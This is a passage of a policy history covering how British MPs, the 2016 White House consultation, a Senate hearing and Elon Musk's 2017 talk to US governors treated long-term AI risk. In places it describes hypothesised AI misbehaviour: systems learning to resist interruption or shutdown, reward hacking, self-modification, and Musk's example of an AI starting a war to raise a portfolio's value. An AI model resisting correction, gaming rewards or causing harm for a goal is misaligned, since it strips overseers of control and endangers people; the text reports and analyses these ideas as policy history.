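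Stringer asked how anyone could hold a system to account without knowing how it reached its conclusions. Cotton-Barratt called this "a real obstacle". He said people understood how the program that had just beaten one of the world's best Go players had learned, but not how it analysed the game. He added that transparency could mean several things, since a system might be clear to its programmers but opaque to its users. Asked whether opacity would limit the use of AI in surgery, where a patient has to consent, he said, "It could." Stringer told him that was a political answer. Cotton-Barratt then said that people might accept an opaque system if the statistics showed it was safer, but that they would be giving something up and perhaps should be unhappy about it.

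Blackwood asked whether it was too early to research ways of verifying that a learning system will do what it should. Cotton-Barratt replied that for most technologies it would be, since a machine is much easier to study once someone has built it. He made an exception for AI only because its effects might be so extreme. This was probably the best short case for early safety research that members heard that day, but he also conceded the main practical objection, that researchers in 2016 had to prepare for systems they could not examine.

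The Conservative MP Chris Green raised "value alignment". Cotton-Barratt said that many of the people concerned about AI's long-term effects were working on it but were still drawing up research agendas. Green said that the moral side of AI should develop as fast as the technical side, and Cotton-Barratt agreed. Green then moved on to another film, *Demolition Man*, and the danger of state surveillance.

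In his last answer, Cotton-Barratt told the committee that aligning machines with human interests might be easy or hard. He said reasonable people held both views, but that this was no reason to assume it would be easy. He asked the government to support academic research on the question or study it internally.

He was careful and modest, but he left out much of the argument. He never used the words "superintelligence" or "extinction", and he did not explain why a capable machine might resist correction. Members learned that human-level AI might arrive within decades and that aligning it might be difficult, but they did not learn how a failure could become a catastrophe, and nobody asked.

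### The October report

Blackwood became a health minister in July, and Tania Mathias replaced her as interim chair. Five members approved the report on 13 September. Stringer and Dowd, who had asked the most pointed questions about control, were not among them. When the committee published the report on 12 October, Mathias said that AI had "some way to go" before it resembled *Star Wars*, according to Wired-Gov's *Government thinking on AI and robotics needs reboot* (2016).

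The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee quoted Cotton-Barratt several times, but selectively.

| What Cotton-Barratt told the committee | How the committee used it |
|---|---|
| Nobody really knows how the Go program beat the best human player | Quoted it in a passage on opaque decisions |
| Developers should aim for "meaningful transparency" | Quoted it as a view that several witnesses shared |
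| AI could help doctors, but it can extract more from the same patient data | Quoted it at length |
| Britain leads research into the long-term questions | Quoted it as evidence of British leadership on AI governance in general |
| Human-level AI is as likely as not by 2040–2050, with a 10% chance in the 2020s | Left it out |
| Today's rules should still work for far more capable systems | Left it out |
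| Machines should consult people about important decisions | Left it out, but quoted Moyes on keeping a human in the loop for weapons |
| Alignment may be easy or hard | Left it out |

The committee applied his remark about leadership more broadly than he had. In the transcript, the "small but growing research community" studies whether human-level AI would turn out well or badly, and he names FHI and CSER as examples. The committee used the same words as evidence that Britain was well placed to govern driverless cars, medical software and everything else in its report. In its conclusions, this became the claim that Britain was "world-leading when it comes to considering the implications of AI".

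The committee did not discuss superintelligence in its own text. The word "superintelligent" appears only in a footnote, in the title of the article by Hawking, Russell, Tegmark and the physicist Frank Wilczek. In part of one paragraph out of 99, the committee wrote that general AI did not yet exist, that people disagreed about when or whether it would, and that Hawking and his co-authors thought dismissing the idea might be "our worst mistake ever". Price's evidence was almost entirely about superintelligence, but the committee cited it in a footnote to support the statement that general AI had not yet been developed. The pages under the heading "Machines versus humans?" are about productivity and jobs.

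The committee's report did include some of the research behind the argument, under "Verification and validation". It mentioned a "kill switch" that DeepMind was developing with Oxford academics, which would let people interrupt an AI system repeatedly without the system learning to avoid it. A system that learns from rewards may learn to prevent interruptions because they can reduce its rewards. This problem is a small version of Bostrom's fourth premise. Armstrong at FHI did the Oxford half of the work, but the committee did not connect it with FHI's evidence.

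In the same paragraph, the committee cited *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a paper by researchers from Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley published four weeks after Cotton-Barratt's appearance. Its lead author, Dario Amodei, now runs the AI company Anthropic. The paper is about accidents that ordinary machine-learning systems might cause, such as a cleaning robot knocking over a vase because its instructions didn't cover vases. The committee gave it one sentence in the main text and a footnote. MPs probably found work like this easier to use than Price's evidence, because they could take it seriously without a view on when, or whether, superintelligence would arrive.

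Three members had also visited DeepMind on 6 June and met two of its founders, Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman. The committee's note of the visit covers Go, Atari games and an app for detecting kidney injury, and records that ethics and safety "must be paramount". It does not mention that DeepMind was trying to build AGI, which Jennings had told the members not to expect in their lifetimes.

The committee thought it was too soon for rules covering the whole field. Its main proposal on governance was a standing Commission on Artificial Intelligence at the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science. Its members would include lawyers, philosophers, scientists, companies, charities and members of the public. The commission would draw up principles for AI and advise the government on "any regulation required on limits to its progression". The committee did not explain this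 phrase, which could cover a limit on how capable AI systems become.

FHI and its partners can claim only part of the credit. Nesta, an innovation charity, had proposed a "Machine Intelligence Commission" in February 2016, before the inquiry opened, and Future Advocacy also asked for something like the Warnock inquiry. Even Jennings had praised the Warnock inquiry, contrasting it with the handling of genetically modified crops, where he thought public engagement had started too late. The idea probably benefited from appealing to people who disagreed about almost everything else in the evidence, but this broad appeal also meant the committee could adopt it without accepting any claims about superintelligence.

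Cotton-Barratt had been lukewarm about a separate body for AI. The government was already planning a council for data ethics, and the Conservative MP Matt Warman asked him whether AI needed one of its own. He replied that data ethics "may be about the right level of foundation for it now", and that the question might need another look in a few years. His institute had asked in writing for a commission, and the committee had invited him to speak for that side, but it went further than he did. It did not, however, adopt Price's condition that the body concentrate on the long term.

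### The government's reply and the missing commission

The committee already had reason to doubt that a new body would be set up. In March 2015 a minister had promised a leadership council for robotics, and when the committee asked what had happened to it, the government replied that "things have moved on since then". The committee's October 2016 report called for both that council and the AI commission.

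The Alan Turing Institute (2016) wrote to the committee about the proposed commission nine days after the report came out. The government responded on 16 January 2017, about three months after the report, although governments normally aim to reply within two. Genevra Richardson and Ottoline Leyser, who were leading a project on data governance for the British Academy and the Royal Society, welcomed the government's "signal that it will draw on expertise" in setting principles and regulation, according to the British Academy (2017). The technologies they had in mind were phones, smart meters and toys. The government never set up a commission at the Turing Institute.

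UK Parliament's *Robotics and artificial intelligence inquiry* page lists the inquiry's closing date as 3 May 2017, the day Parliament dissolved for a general election. That November the government announced a Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, an advisory body that took on some of the work the committee had described. The centre was not the independent standing commission the committee had recommended, and it had no special brief for long-term risk.

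Members of the House of Lords made the Warnock comparison again in January 2026. In a debate on 8 January, a speaker cited the 14-day rule as a British model for AI and noted that it had lasted 40 years (Parallel Parliament, *AI Systems*, 2026). On 26 January, Baroness Harding asked whether the government would consider a similar commission on "the ethical frameworks for superintelligence". According to Parallel Parliament's *Superintelligent AI Debate* (2026), she was concerned that the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, was working out what AI does rather than what it should do. The minister, Baroness Lloyd, began her answer with the institute's scientific work.

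Later that week, another peer took up Harding's point, saying in Westminster Brief's *Superintelligent AI* that Warnock had considered the moral question "before, not after, the technology was available". That is true of keeping embryos alive for 14 days, which nobody could do in 1984, but not of IVF itself, since the first IVF baby was about four years old when Warnock started work.

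## The White House consultation and the first Senate hearing on AI, 2016

On 27 June 2016, just under five weeks after Cotton-Barratt spoke to MPs, the US Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which advises the president, published a request for information (RFI) asking the public for its views on AI. The White House report that followed came out on 12 October, the same day as the Commons committee's, and a Senate subcommittee held a hearing seven weeks later. The White House directly discussed superintelligence, which the MPs had barely mentioned, and explained why it should have almost no effect on policy.

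### The request and the replies

OSTP's *Request for Information on Artificial Intelligence* (2016) listed eleven topics, one of which was "the safety and control issues for AI". The others included law, jobs, training, data sets and prizes. Anyone could send a reply of up to 2,000 words by web form, fax or post until 22 July. OSTP also ran public workshops, including one on safety and control with Carnegie Mellon University. The Future of Life Institute reported that Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, opened the series by arguing that there was ample time to deal with AGI later.

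Two White House officials, Felten and Lyons (2016), reported 161 responses. Fewer people than that responded, because one person's answers to three questions count as three responses and a student's reply appears twice. The responses also varied in quality. OSTP's published collection, *Request for Information on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), includes a long essay on detecting breakdowns in city services and, shortly after it, the advice to "Use Clarke's three laws!", which presumably meant Asimov's. Another member of the public asked, "Haven't any of you seen Terminator?" and imagined a machine that knows people can turn it off and does not want them to. This is close to Bostrom's fourth premise, although the respondent thought the trouble would start when robots became self-aware.

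The specialists' replies are easier to find in MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016), which reprints parts of 14 of them. Nate Soares, MIRI's director, wrote that researchers worried a system might pursue its programmed goals "all too well" when those goals were not quite what its makers intended. He said this had little to do with films in which machines become conscious and rebel. Tim Day of the US Chamber of Commerce, the business lobby, told the same officials that fears of rogue AI assume machines can become sentient. Some members of the public did assume this, but MIRI did not, so Day's objection did not address the argument that most needed an answer.

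Soares's colleague Andrew Critch criticised the habits of machine-learning researchers, who often find it quicker to build something and see what happens than to predict the result. Critch wanted them to learn from computer security, where people spend much of their time trying to break their own systems. He accepted that trial and error was useful for the AI of 2016, but thought it the wrong way to build a superintelligent machine.

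FHI's reply, under Bostrom's name, was the most practical. It offered four "shovel ready" research topics, borrowing a phrase American politicians use for building projects that can start at once:

- Scalable oversight: how to keep a learning system behaving as intended when people can give it little feedback or none.
- Interruptibility: how to remove a system's incentive to resist when people try to stop it. This was the "kill switch" work that the Commons committee also mentioned.
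- Reward hacking: how to prevent destructive shortcuts, such as a system causing problems in order to earn rewards for solving them.
- Value learning: how to infer what people want without asking them directly, given that they are not perfectly rational.

Anthony Aguirre, replying for FLI, argued that any formal statement of human values will probably leave out things people take for granted, as King Midas did when he asked for everything he touched to turn to gold. He also described how people could lose control of AI without an intelligence explosion. As AI systems become more effective, organisations will be under pressure to rely on them for efficiency, even when nobody fully understands them any more. Huw Price sent OSTP the same "mega-Keynes" story he had sent to MPs. The researcher Ian Goodfellow, replying for OpenAI, wrote that over the very long term it would be important to build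 systems "aligned with their users' values", and that public money could help researchers start early. Manuel Beltran of Boeing, who was outside this circle, sent one of the gloomiest replies, writing that AGI had "dubious benefits and ominous consequences".

The groups concerned about AI risk asked for little beyond research. MIRI wanted incentives for developers to cooperate across companies and countries rather than race each other, but it recommended "against broad regulatory interventions". It thought the government would do better to fund technical safety work, given how uncertain experts were and how much good AI might do.

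Ryan Hagemann of the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, thought even the discussion was premature. He wrote that "fanciful doomsday scenarios" belonged in science fiction and "high-school debate clubs", and that officials should not use alarming language about a risk nobody could quantify. Nobody could quantify it, but as Beckstead and Ord had told the British government, a new technology has no track record from which to estimate its dangers, so the lack of an estimate is not evidence that the risk is small. Hagemann also thought private companies were already addressing the problem. His example was OpenAI, which he quoted as being "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", though it added a for-profit arm three years later.

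The reply from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main professional body, was more awkward for MIRI and FHI. Stephen Smith wrote on its behalf that most AI researchers were sceptical of Bostrom's account of superintelligence, and that successes at Go and quiz shows had given people a false impression of general intelligence. Yet Smith wanted the government to fund a new discipline of "AI Safety Engineering". He also asked it to consider limiting the speed and scale of automated decisions in some settings so that people could keep up with them. AAAI was more open to restrictions on this point than MIRI was. Its main disagreement with MIRI and FHI was over Smith's claim that losing control of an AI system is "no different from" losing control of any other autonomous system. If he was right, engineers could adapt existing methods. Bostrom's fourth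 premise implies that he was wrong about advanced systems because, unlike a runaway train, they could have a reason to stop people from regaining control.

### "Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence"

The report came from the National Science and Technology Council (NSTC), which coordinates science policy across federal agencies. A new subcommittee on machine learning and AI wrote it, and the council's Committee on Technology reviewed it and agreed with its contents. The report made 23 recommendations, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Commerce Announces First Artificial Intelligence Hearing* (2016).

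In its main text, NSTC described how an intelligence explosion might leave humans "no longer in control of their destiny at best and extinct at worst". It called this a "dystopian vision" and contrasted it with a more positive one, held by many researchers, in which AI systems serve as assistants and teammates. The passage covers roughly what Bostrom had told the Lords in 2014. Like his answer, it leaves out why a superintelligent system would do harm, although Soares and Aguirre had both just explained this to OSTP.

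The NSTC concluded that long-term concerns "should have little impact on current policy". It argued that the right policies for the near to medium term were "almost exactly the same" whether or not the fears were justified. It said the government should work on the security, privacy and safety problems of existing AI, and invest in research on longer-term capabilities and how to manage them. If that was right, officials didn't need to decide how likely superintelligence was to set these policies.

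The reasoning is valid, but it assumes that the two sets of policies are the same, and they might differ on at least speed and transparency. Bostrom had told the Lords that somebody worried about humanity's very long-term future might not want faster progress in computing at all, whereas a government without that worry has good reason to hurry. In *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI*, the computer scientist Hibbard complained that the government had recommended openness mainly for state and local systems that received federal money. He wanted it for the purpose and methods of every advanced AI system, because he expected people to lose their say in policy once they could no longer follow what the most intelligent minds were discussing. He thought the recommendations were weak because officials had underestimated AI.

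Still, the people most worried about superintelligence had given NSTC little reason to doubt its premise. They had mostly asked for research, which NSTC recommended. MIRI called the result "very promising" and the recommendations on AGI "reasonable". Six days before the report came out, Baum (2016), who runs a small American institute on catastrophic risks, had argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that some measures would help with both near-term and long-term dangers, and that people worried about either should therefore act together now. NSTC used much the same observation to argue that superintelligence should not be "the main driver of public policy".

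The report's forecast was less careful than its argument. The NSTC endorsed what it called a consensus among private-sector experts that general AI was "at least decades" away. But the report also cited a survey in which half of the AI researchers who replied thought human-level AI was at least 50% likely by 2040, only 24 years away. Anyone who gives even odds by 2040 will normally allow some chance of a much earlier date, as Cotton-Barratt had when he told MPs about a 10% chance in the 2020s.

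NSTC suggested monitoring progress in AI by repeating expert surveys often enough to see opinion change, running forecasting tournaments with cash prizes for accurate predictions, and analysing trends in publications and patents. It had also asked researchers how officials would recognise that general AI was getting close. Some expected single systems to handle steadily broader and less structured tasks, up to a robot that could do all of a household's cleaning as well as a person. Some looked for one method that would replace the separate methods then used for different problems. Others were waiting for a solution to a specific difficulty, most often transfer learning, which means applying what a system has learned to new kinds of task. Large language models have since achieved much of both the single method and the transfer, so these were sensible signs to watch for, but NSTC did not say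 what the government should do when it saw one.

President Obama expressed a similar view in an interview with *Wired* that autumn. He said that general AI was still "a reasonably long way away" and that he had told his national security team to worry more about near-term threats. He and his colleagues had spoken to people such as Elon Musk who were concerned about superintelligence, and he saw "some prudence" in thinking about benchmarks that would show general intelligence was approaching. Whether it took three decades or five, or never came, he said, "our kids, or our grandkids" would be able to see it coming and work out what to do.

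Monitoring is a reasonable plan if progress is gradual and the warning signs are clear. Bostrom's second premise is that the last stretch may be quick, and Cotton-Barratt had told MPs in May that safety research might have to start before anyone could examine the systems in question. Obama had little time to set up any monitoring, as he left office 100 days after the report appeared. The White House published one follow-up, *Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and the Economy*, on 20 December 2016, and it was about jobs.

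### "The Dawn of Artificial Intelligence"

Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, chaired the 30 November hearing of the Senate Commerce Committee's Subcommittee on Space, Science, and Competitiveness, and called it the first congressional hearing on AI. *The Transformative Impact of Robots and Automation* (2016) records a Joint Economic Committee hearing on a related subject that May. Cruz's office made the safer claim that the November hearing was the first "focused solely" on AI, in *Sen. Cruz Chairs First Congressional Hearing on Artificial Intelligence*.

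Cruz invited five witnesses, and four appeared: Eric Horvitz, who ran Microsoft's main research laboratory; Andrew Moore, the dean of computer science at Carnegie Mellon; Greg Brockman, OpenAI's co-founder and chief technology officer; and Steve Chien, who worked on autonomous spacecraft at NASA. The fifth, a cancer geneticist, is missing from the list in the Computing Research Association's account, *Senate Committee Examines the "Dawn of Artificial Intelligence"*. In his opening statement, Cruz talked about growth, health care, privacy and the danger of "ceding leadership" to China and Russia.

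In his written statement, Brockman asked for more money for basic research. The government had spent about $1.1 billion on unclassified AI work in 2015, and he cited evidence from the president's chief economist that the best level of spending on basic research in general was two to four times the actual level. He also asked for more AI academics, and for grants to bring in lawyers, philosophers and farming experts.

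Brockman's second request was for public contests and measurement. He had good examples. In 2004 the Pentagon's research agency held a race for driverless cars over 150 miles of desert, and the best entrant covered seven miles. Three years later, six of eleven teams finished a course that imitated city streets. ImageNet, an image-recognition contest that began in 2010, was too hard for the systems of the time until a neural network won it in 2012 and set off the AI boom. Brockman told the senators that "we're moving from an era of narrow AI systems to general ones". He said the general systems would combine many abilities, improvise when they ran into trouble, and need new kinds of test. He also wanted the government to track the whole field and forecast important applications.

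Finally, he asked for coordination between industry and government on safety, security and ethics. The internet's designers had treated security as an afterthought, he wrote, and companies were still dealing with the consequences. He mentioned "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", co-written by OpenAI researchers. He also supported the NSTC's proposal for regular meetings with industry, where companies could learn what to measure in their own work to give officials the "telemetry" they needed.

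Someone worried about AGI could support nearly all of this, and the proposals on measurement would have helped with exactly the problem Obama described. But Brockman never mentioned superintelligence or loss of control. Nor did he repeat the point about aligning AI with its users' values that his colleague Goodfellow had made to OSTP four months earlier. A senator reading the statement would have learned that general systems were coming without learning why anyone at OpenAI was worried about them. Brockman may simply have fitted his case to a subcommittee on competitiveness. He ended by saying that the United States "must lead" in AI, with no word about the race that MIRI wanted governments to discourage. (He spoke to Congress again in 2018, which a later section covers.)

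The Microsoft witness addressed advanced AI risk more directly. In *Reflections on the Status and Future of Artificial Intelligence*, Horvitz (2016) told the senators of fears that smart systems might modify themselves and "shift their own operating parameters", and listed this among the problems that needed research. He wrote that as systems gain autonomy, the values guiding their decisions should match those of people and society. He also warned that AI could influence people's beliefs without their noticing. Horvitz was not an alarmist, and as president of the AAAI he had convened the 2009 panel that was sceptical of an intelligence explosion. His closing recommendations concentrated on research funding, data, ethics, privacy and training, and none dealt with self-modifying systems.

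Moore's (2016) statement covered AI's uses, research, regulation and what he called the "talent war". He estimated that one graduate with expert AI training added $5 million to $10 million to a company's bottom line. He endorsed NSTC's call for a science of safety because the usual ways of verifying software do not fully work on systems that keep learning. Like Brockman, he wrote of a move from narrow to general AI, and he credited deep learning with creating the potential for it. Seven weeks earlier, NSTC had described a "broad chasm" between the two.

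Cruz raised long-term risk in person much as the MPs had. "In a nod to Terminator, does anyone know when Skynet goes online?" he asked, according to Route Fifty, a news site for state and local officials. He also asked whether Musk was right to worry about "summoning the demon". Musk was then co-chair of OpenAI, as Brockman had noted in his statement to the subcommittee.

Horvitz replied that there was a lot of hyperbole, especially from Hollywood, and that nothing like Skynet was possible with current technology. But he said it was worth working now on basic questions such as how to stop systems from changing their own programming. CRA also reports him saying that people should stretch their ideas of what could go wrong in order to prevent it. Moore called existing systems "idiot savants" that could deal only with specific kinds of data. All the witnesses agreed that there was no imminent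 threat but that it was time to start thinking about the issue. This was a better answer than Stringer had received from his first panel in May, but it still focused on Skynet, and a senator could easily have taken it as reassurance.

Brockman thought general AI could be "ten to a hundred years away", according to The Register's *American supremacy, space, liability, funding, openness*. The early end of that range was 2026, much sooner than the NSTC's "at least decades", but he advised concentrating on questions that people could already answer. He told the senators that the biggest risk was losing the openness of AI research. In his written statement, he said that industry laboratories were "publishing everything they discover". OpenAI later stopped publishing the technical details of its leading models.

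Reporters disagreed about what had dominated the afternoon hearing. Inverse reported that it was jobs, while Engadget's *US lead on AI will shrink without more funding and education* (2016) stressed competition from China and India and dismissed the "limp Skynet joke" in passing. CRA, which lobbies for research funding, took the hearing mainly as a case for such funding. According to its catalogue entry, the Senate Commerce Committee's official record, *The dawn of artificial intelligence* (2017), came out the year after the hearing. The subcommittee did not have to follow the hearing with a report, and no department had to reply to the witnesses.

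## Elon Musk's warning to the US governors, July 2017

Nicola Blackwood and Ted Cruz had both quoted Elon Musk's line about "summoning the demon". On 15 July 2017, seven and a half months after Cruz's hearing, a group of US state governors could question Musk in person. He was blunter than any witness before the MPs or the senators had been. He told the governors that AI was "a fundamental existential risk for human civilization" and that governments should regulate it before it did any harm.

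### The session in Providence

Musk spoke in Providence, Rhode Island, at the summer meeting of the National Governors Association (NGA), the body through which governors share ideas and lobby Washington. More than 30 governors attended, according to the NGA's *NGA Summer Meeting Highlights Innovation, International Collaboration*. At the closing plenary, Musk took questions from Brian Sandoval, the governor of Nevada and the association's incoming chair. Musk took no oath, and nobody had to write a report or reply to him afterwards. Sandoval was proud that his state was home to Tesla's giant battery factory, as the NGA's *Nevada Governor Brian Sandoval Announces Elon Musk To Appear* shows, and Nevada had given Tesla tax breaks to build it.

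AI took up about a fifth of the conversation, judging by the transcript from The Singju Post. The rest was about electric cars, solar power, space travel and Tesla's share price. The transcript is unofficial and contains mistakes. For example, it has Musk discussing "$13 billion" in Nevada tax breaks, but the $50 million to $60 million a year he mentions would total little more than $1 billion over 20 years. The main quotations on AI, however, match those in a news report from the same day, *Elon Musk Says Artificial Intelligence Is the 'Greatest Risk We Face'* (Morris, 2017).

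Before AI came up, Sandoval asked what governors should keep in mind when making innovation policy. Musk warned them that regulations "are immortal" unless somebody repeals them. His example was the old rule in many states that someone carrying a lantern had to walk ahead of a car.

Sandoval later relayed a question about whether robots would take everybody's jobs, but Musk started with safety. He said he had seen the most advanced AI and that people should be really concerned, but that they would not know how to react "until people see robots going down the street killing people". He said that normally bad things happen, the public protests, and years later the government sets up an agency over the industry's objections. This process had been good enough for car accidents, plane crashes, faulty drugs and bad food, which harmed some people but not society as a whole. He argued that AI threatened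 civilisation, so by the time governments reacted it would be too late.

Musk added that even libertarians would not want to abolish the aviation regulator and trust manufacturers not to cut corners after a bad quarter. He said AI companies also had to race, because a competitor that got ahead would crush them and shareholders would complain if one company slowed down alone. He argued that only a regulator could make all of them pause until it was satisfied that they could proceed safely. MIRI had described the same race to the White House a year earlier but had recommended against broad regulation. On jobs, Musk said that robots would do everything better than people and that he was not sure what to do about it, and Sandoval then asked about the launch of Tesla's Model 3.

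Seven governors then asked questions, two of them about AI. Doug Burgum of North Dakota asked about hackers taking over cars, and Musk said that passengers needed a button that "no amount of software can override". This safeguard for cars was the most specific one he described all afternoon. If Bostrom's fourth premise is right, a similar button might not work on a very capable AI.

John Hickenlooper of Colorado, a Democrat, read Musk's claim about existential risk back to him and asked what a group of leaders should do about it. Musk told them to learn as much as possible and to look at the pace of progress. He said DeepMind's Go program had beaten the world's best player, which people had thought was 20 years away or would never happen. He added that robots could now learn to walk from nothing within hours.

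Musk worried most about an intelligence with no body, spread across the network, which could start a war using fake news and forged emails. He gave an example that he stressed was hypothetical. An AI told to maximise the value of a share portfolio buys shares in arms companies, bets against consumer companies and starts a war. To start the war, it hacks an airline's computers, routes a plane over a war zone and sends an anonymous tip that an enemy aircraft is overhead. Musk was thinking of the Malaysian airliner that a missile had brought down over Ukraine in 2014. According to Vanian's *Mark Zuckerberg Argues Against Elon Musk's View of Artificial Intelligence… Again* (2017), Musk had already told a shorter version in a Werner Herzog documentary.

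Doug Ducey, the Republican governor of Arizona, had spent much of his time in office getting rid of regulations, and was surprised that Musk wanted new ones "before we know exactly what we're dealing with". He said that if somebody described an explosive gas with no colour, smell or taste, people would want to ban it, and then there would be no natural gas. He asked what kind of rules Musk had in mind beyond "slow down".

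Musk replied that the first step was to "gain insight". He said the government should set up an ordinary regulatory agency to find out what AI companies were doing, and write safety rules only once it understood their work. He expected companies to "squawk" and say that the work would move to China, but said Boeing had not moved there to escape aviation rules. He predicted that once the government was aware, people would be "extremely afraid, as they should be".

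### How much of the argument holds

Musk's case for insight is good. An agency that only gathers information is fairly cheap, and because agencies take years to set up, it makes sense to start early if a serious and irreversible harm is even modestly likely. A governor could accept this without believing that AI was the biggest risk of all. It also answers Ducey, because officials who didn't know what they were dealing with had a reason to find out. Ducey's own example, natural gas, also supports Musk. States required companies to add a smell to the gas so that people would notice leaks, but did not ban it. Texas did so in 1937, after an explosion killed about 300 people at a school, which is the sort of delay Musk was complaining about.

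A regulator with the power to make companies pause is a much bigger request, and it depends on claims that Musk did not support on stage:

- AI could end civilisation. The share-portfolio example is a fair illustration of Bostrom's third premise, because the AI has no malice and is doing its job. But a war need not be the end of civilisation, and Musk didn't explain why people could not switch the system off once they noticed. He left out the fourth premise, as Bostrom had with the Lords in 2014.
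- It is the biggest risk. Musk gave no probability and did not compare AI with nuclear war or pandemics.
- The harm would come too quickly for governments to react. His evidence was Go and walking robots, both narrow AI. They show that experts can be surprised, but not that general AI is close or that its arrival would be sudden.
- A regulator could tell when a system was safe. Aviation regulators can do this largely because investigators have spent decades studying crashes. By Musk's own account, nobody would get the chance to learn about AI that way.

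Musk was also asking the wrong officials. The American regulators he named were all federal, and no governor could make a laboratory in another state pause its work, let alone one in London or Beijing.

Nobody on stage returned to the lantern rule, which was itself a precaution against a new machine that people did not yet understand. If regulations are never repealed, a hasty rule on AI could do harm for a long time. This is a better argument for Ducey's position than the one about gas. Gathering information first reduces this danger, but Musk had also said that governments needed to act "pronto".

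Musk's warning made an impression, but Hickenlooper and Vanian both took it to be about misuse, which was perhaps not what he intended. UNICRI's director had understood Bostrom's talk in 2015 in much the same way. According to NPR's *Musk's Warning Sparks Call For Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2017), Hickenlooper said that "you could have heard a pin drop" and that he had thought about the warning more than anything else that weekend. But the dangers he described were weapons and somebody shutting off a city's electricity or water. Vanian took the portfolio example to be about AI causing wars "if used unethically", although the portfolio's owner only wants a good return.

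On a call with Tesla investors on 2 August, Musk restated only the modest part of his case. *Elon Musk Thinks Governments Should Study Artificial Intelligence* (Korosec, 2017) reports that he called insight "different from oversight" and said he was not asking anyone to stop developing AI. He dismissed some of the writing about him as "straw man" exaggeration. He had a point, but in Providence he had wanted regulators who could tell the whole industry to slow down.

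### The replies

Most AI researchers quoted in the press that week thought Musk was wrong. Pedro Domingos of the University of Washington tweeted only "sigh", according to Inverse's *A.I. Scientists to Elon Musk*. François Chollet, who worked on deep learning at Google, tweeted that AI made a few existing threats worse but that it was "unclear that it creates any new ones", according to Futurism's *AI Researchers Disagree With Elon Musk's Warnings About Artificial Intelligence*. Chollet had identified the real disagreement, since a system that pursues its own goals against its makers' wishes would be a new kind of threat, but he had no room to argue the point in a tweet.

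Two days after the speech, the roboticist Rodney Brooks told an audience at MIT that the people who give such warnings "don't work in artificial intelligence themselves", according to Axios' *Robotics experts dismiss Musk's call for AI regulation*. That was true of Musk and Hawking but not of Stuart Russell, co-author of the field's standard textbook. Brooks also suggested regulating the self-driving system in Musk's Teslas, which was a fair point. Tye Brady of Amazon Robotics said that "we will always be in charge of our technology", which only asserts what is in dispute.

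Yann LeCun, Facebook's head of AI, told NPR that the desire to dominate is linked to testosterone, not intelligence. He may be right, but the AI in Musk's example starts a war because war is profitable, not because it wants to dominate anybody.

Subbarao Kambhampati, the president of the AAAI, called Musk's worries far-fetched and told Inverse that the 2016 White House report had left out superintelligence because it was not a valid concern. In fact, the NSTC discussed superintelligence in the report before largely setting it aside, so Kambhampati could have made nearly the same case by quoting the report accurately.

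Discover's *Artificial Intelligence Experts Respond to Elon Musk's Dire Warning for U.S. Governors* collected longer answers. Oren Etzioni, who had spoken at the White House workshops in 2016, wrote that AI "needs regulation like the Pacific ocean needs global warming". He wanted better public information instead, and research on AI systems that would monitor other AI systems. The other two notable replies were more mixed:

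- Toby Walsh, an AI professor in Sydney, called Musk alarmist. Most of the 300 leading researchers in a survey Walsh had run expected human-level machines to take at least 50 more years, and he trusted safety researchers to have the safeguards ready by then. But he agreed that governments should start regulating now, because of biased algorithms, autonomous weapons and the loss of privacy.
- Martin Ford, who writes about automation, thought Musk's fear was legitimate but probably 30 to 50 years away or more. He opposed immediate regulation because America was competing with China.

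Walsh supported Musk's policy but did not accept his reason for it, while Ford accepted the reason but did not support the policy. A governor who read only that the experts disagreed with Musk would not have known that each of them partly agreed with him.

The most famous reply came from Mark Zuckerberg, who said in a live Facebook broadcast on 23 July that people who "drum up these doomsday scenarios" were being "pretty irresponsible". He did not name Musk. Two days later, Musk answered that Zuckerberg's understanding of the subject was "limited", according to *Musk, Zuckerberg duel over artificial intelligence* (2017). Neither man gave an argument that the governors could have used.

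Musk had few outright defenders. A commentary in Fortune (2017) said AI would not cause anything worse than a nuclear war in the short term, but that the long-term outlook was "less clear". Law & Liberty's *Accelerate Rather than Regulate Artificial Intelligence* agreed with Musk that AI was making huge progress, but concluded that governments should speed it up, partly because this offered the best hope of stopping malevolent AI. A contributor to Issues in Science and Technology's *Eyes on AI* rejected existential risk as a reason for regulating AI development in general, but still wanted somebody to monitor the science, which is close to what Musk had told Ducey.

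Musk gave his best defence in February 2018, after the psychologist Steven Pinker said that Musk would stop building self-driving cars if he were serious. Musk replied that Pinker had confused narrow AI, such as a car's, with general AI (Morris 2018). The distinction also answers Brooks's remark about Teslas. But Musk had blurred it himself in Providence by citing narrow systems as evidence that general AI was dangerous.

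### What the states did

Hickenlooper told NPR that a group of governors from both parties might work on possible solutions together. No such group on AI risk seems to have formed. The association's summary of the meeting mentions Musk's session but not his warning.

Sandoval used the session to launch a year-long initiative on innovation. It ended in 2018 with two sets of advice for governors, one on energy and one on transport, which covered smart grids, drones and self-driving cars (National Governors Association, *NGA Releases Roadmaps for Governors on Transportation and Energy Innovation*). A separate programme, NGA Future, began with self-driving cars, 3-D printing and internet-connected devices (Route Fifty, *Governors prep for disruptive technology*, 2017). It had added AI by May 2018, but Route Fifty's *Preparing Governors for the Next Tech Disruption* (2018) quotes the programme's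 director as most interested in how automation would change work.

Vermont came closest to following Musk's advice. On 21 May 2018, Governor Phil Scott, who had heard Musk speak in Providence, signed a law creating an AI task force (Vermont Legislature, 2018, *H.378 (Act 137)*). One member of the committee that considered the bill said that "we need to know whether we need to be regulating" (VTDigger, 2018), much like Musk's answer to Ducey. But Brian Cina, the bill's sponsor, had first proposed a commission in the 2017 session, probably before Musk spoke. New York, Alabama and Washington also had task forces by August 2019 (Vanian, 2019, *How State Politics Is Playing a Huge Role in Artificial Intelligence*), but none has a known link to Musk's speech.

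### Musk's interests

Musk was then running Tesla, SpaceX and the brain-implant company Neuralink, and was co-chairman of OpenAI, as The Register's *AI bots will kill us all!* (2017) noted. He did not mention OpenAI on stage, though he probably had it partly in mind when he said he had seen the most advanced AI. The news agency AP reported that he also asked some governors to lift state laws that stopped Tesla from selling cars directly to customers, and that he met some governors privately.

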